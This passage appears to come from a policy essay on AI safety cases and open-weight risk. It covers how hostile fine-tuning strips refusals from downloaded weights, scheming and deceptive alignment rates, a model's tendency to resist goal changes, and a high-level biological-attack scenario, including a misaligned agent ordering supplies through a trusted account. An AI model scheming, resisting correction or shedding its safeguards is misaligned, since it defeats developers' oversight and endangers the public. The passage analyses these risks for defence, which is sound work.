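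Their account also fills a gap in the sociotechnical critique, which barely addresses weights that leave the system. Aircraft engineers have a category called "particular risks" for failures that spread far beyond one part. Fragments from a burst engine, for example, can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines that designers separated for safety. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating weight theft the same way. Downstream safety therefore already has a category for a component that can defeat the protections around it, though they say engineers still need methods for working out the consequences.

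Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more critical of how AI researchers have borrowed from safety engineering. They examine what they call "alignment safety cases", which AI researchers and developers write for frontier models. In their view, too many of these begin when the model is finished and amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none. Engineers can justify flying an aircraft because they made and recorded careful decisions from the first design onwards, not merely because it did not crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, from choosing the training data until they retire the model.

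Their outline of a better case covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each, it calls for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The outline leaves the measurements blank, so it shows what a developer would have to prove but not that anyone can prove it.

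The outline's identity checks, restricted access and monitoring don't carry over to a downloaded model. The remaining controls, filtered data and trained refusals, give less protection than they seem to. In one example, Feakins and colleagues reduce the CBRN risk with RLHF, then reduce the remaining risk with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. These may work as two layers on a hosted service, but both are in the same weights, so one round of hostile fine-tuning on a downloaded model could remove both, a kind of shared failure that safety engineers try to design systems to avoid.

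The outline fits deceptive alignment better, because a developer running its own model keeps all the controls. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Whether it should depends on how many times the model runs. At a rate of 0.5%, a million runs would include 5,000 cases of scheming, and the developer would need other controls that could handle all of them.

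The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also combines the two approaches. Its safety chapter tells developers of the most advanced models to consider four kinds of risk source: the model's capabilities, its propensities, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools) and the context of its release and use. Propensities include misalignment with human intentions and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The code lists vulnerability to theft and to the removal of safeguards separately from propensities. This distinction is useful because a model can behave very well and still be easy to steal or strip of its safeguards, so a developer that reported only good behaviour would leave that vulnerability unaddressed.

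### A biological attack with a downloaded model

Suppose a small group wants to cause an epidemic, and a developer has published a model good enough at biology to help. The table follows the attack from the model's training to the outbreak.

| Step | Measures in the model | Measures outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains the model | Filter out material on biological threats; train refusals | Rules that require testing |
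| The developer publishes the weights | None beyond those already in the weights | Test a version without refusals, then delay or withhold release |
| Somebody removes the refusals and shares the altered copy | Resistance to fine-tuning, which is weak at present | Hosting sites take the copy down |
| The group asks the model for advice | Gaps left by filtering make the answers worse | Almost none, since nobody else sees the questions |
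| The group orders materials | None | Suppliers check customers and DNA orders |
| The group produces and releases the pathogen | None | Police and intelligence work |
| People fall ill | None | Disease surveillance, protective equipment, vaccines |

Model-level measures apply only to the upper part of the table, and once the weights are published, only the filtering is likely to matter much. Nearly everything else depends on institutions.

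The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard researchers in October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack that has not yet happened. It makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. In this scenario, the developer decides what goes into the training data and whether to publish the model. Distributors decide whether to keep hosting an altered copy. Governments decide whether to require testing before release and checks on DNA orders. A good choice by any of them might prevent the attack, so blaming the weights alone would be misleading.

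Casper, one of the Belfer Center's four authors, explained to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. That matches thresholds in some AI laws but is far below the mass death at issue in the case for weights. Casper also predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This fits the view that removable safeguards are the weak point, but it would be hard to refute, because after an attack with a closed model most people would judge its safeguards to have been poor.

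Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will make this much difference. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that many expected threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. These assessments are probably right about most groups, but a catastrophe would need only one unusual group, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience.

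Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempt at biological weapons failed. It sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 using a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI could guide a similar group through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading it. The paper adds that some models without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Test scores do not show that a model could get a group through months of laboratory work, but Aum's failure suggests that expertise was one of the things it lacked.

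Some invented figures show how far outside measures could make up for a model's help. Suppose that without AI a determined group has a 50% chance of settling on a workable plan, a 20% chance of then getting the materials, a 5% chance of making the pathogen and a 50% chance of releasing it before anyone intervenes. Its overall chance is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025

or one in 400. If advice from the model raises the third figure from 5% to 25%, the overall chance rises to one in 80. Suppliers could cancel this out by cutting the group's chance of getting materials from 20% to 4%. That would be a demanding improvement, but it would work against every model, including those that other developers publish later. Filtering the training data would work only for models whose developers had done it.

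Now suppose the model itself has the harmful aim, and a laboratory uses it as an agent to order supplies. Suppliers could still refuse a suspicious order, and health services could still respond to an outbreak. But the agent would order through a trusted customer's account, which the group in the first case did not have, so the suppliers' checks would be weaker. The laboratory would also have no reason to undo the model's alignment, so training that removed the harmful aim could prevent the attack before the agent ordered anything.
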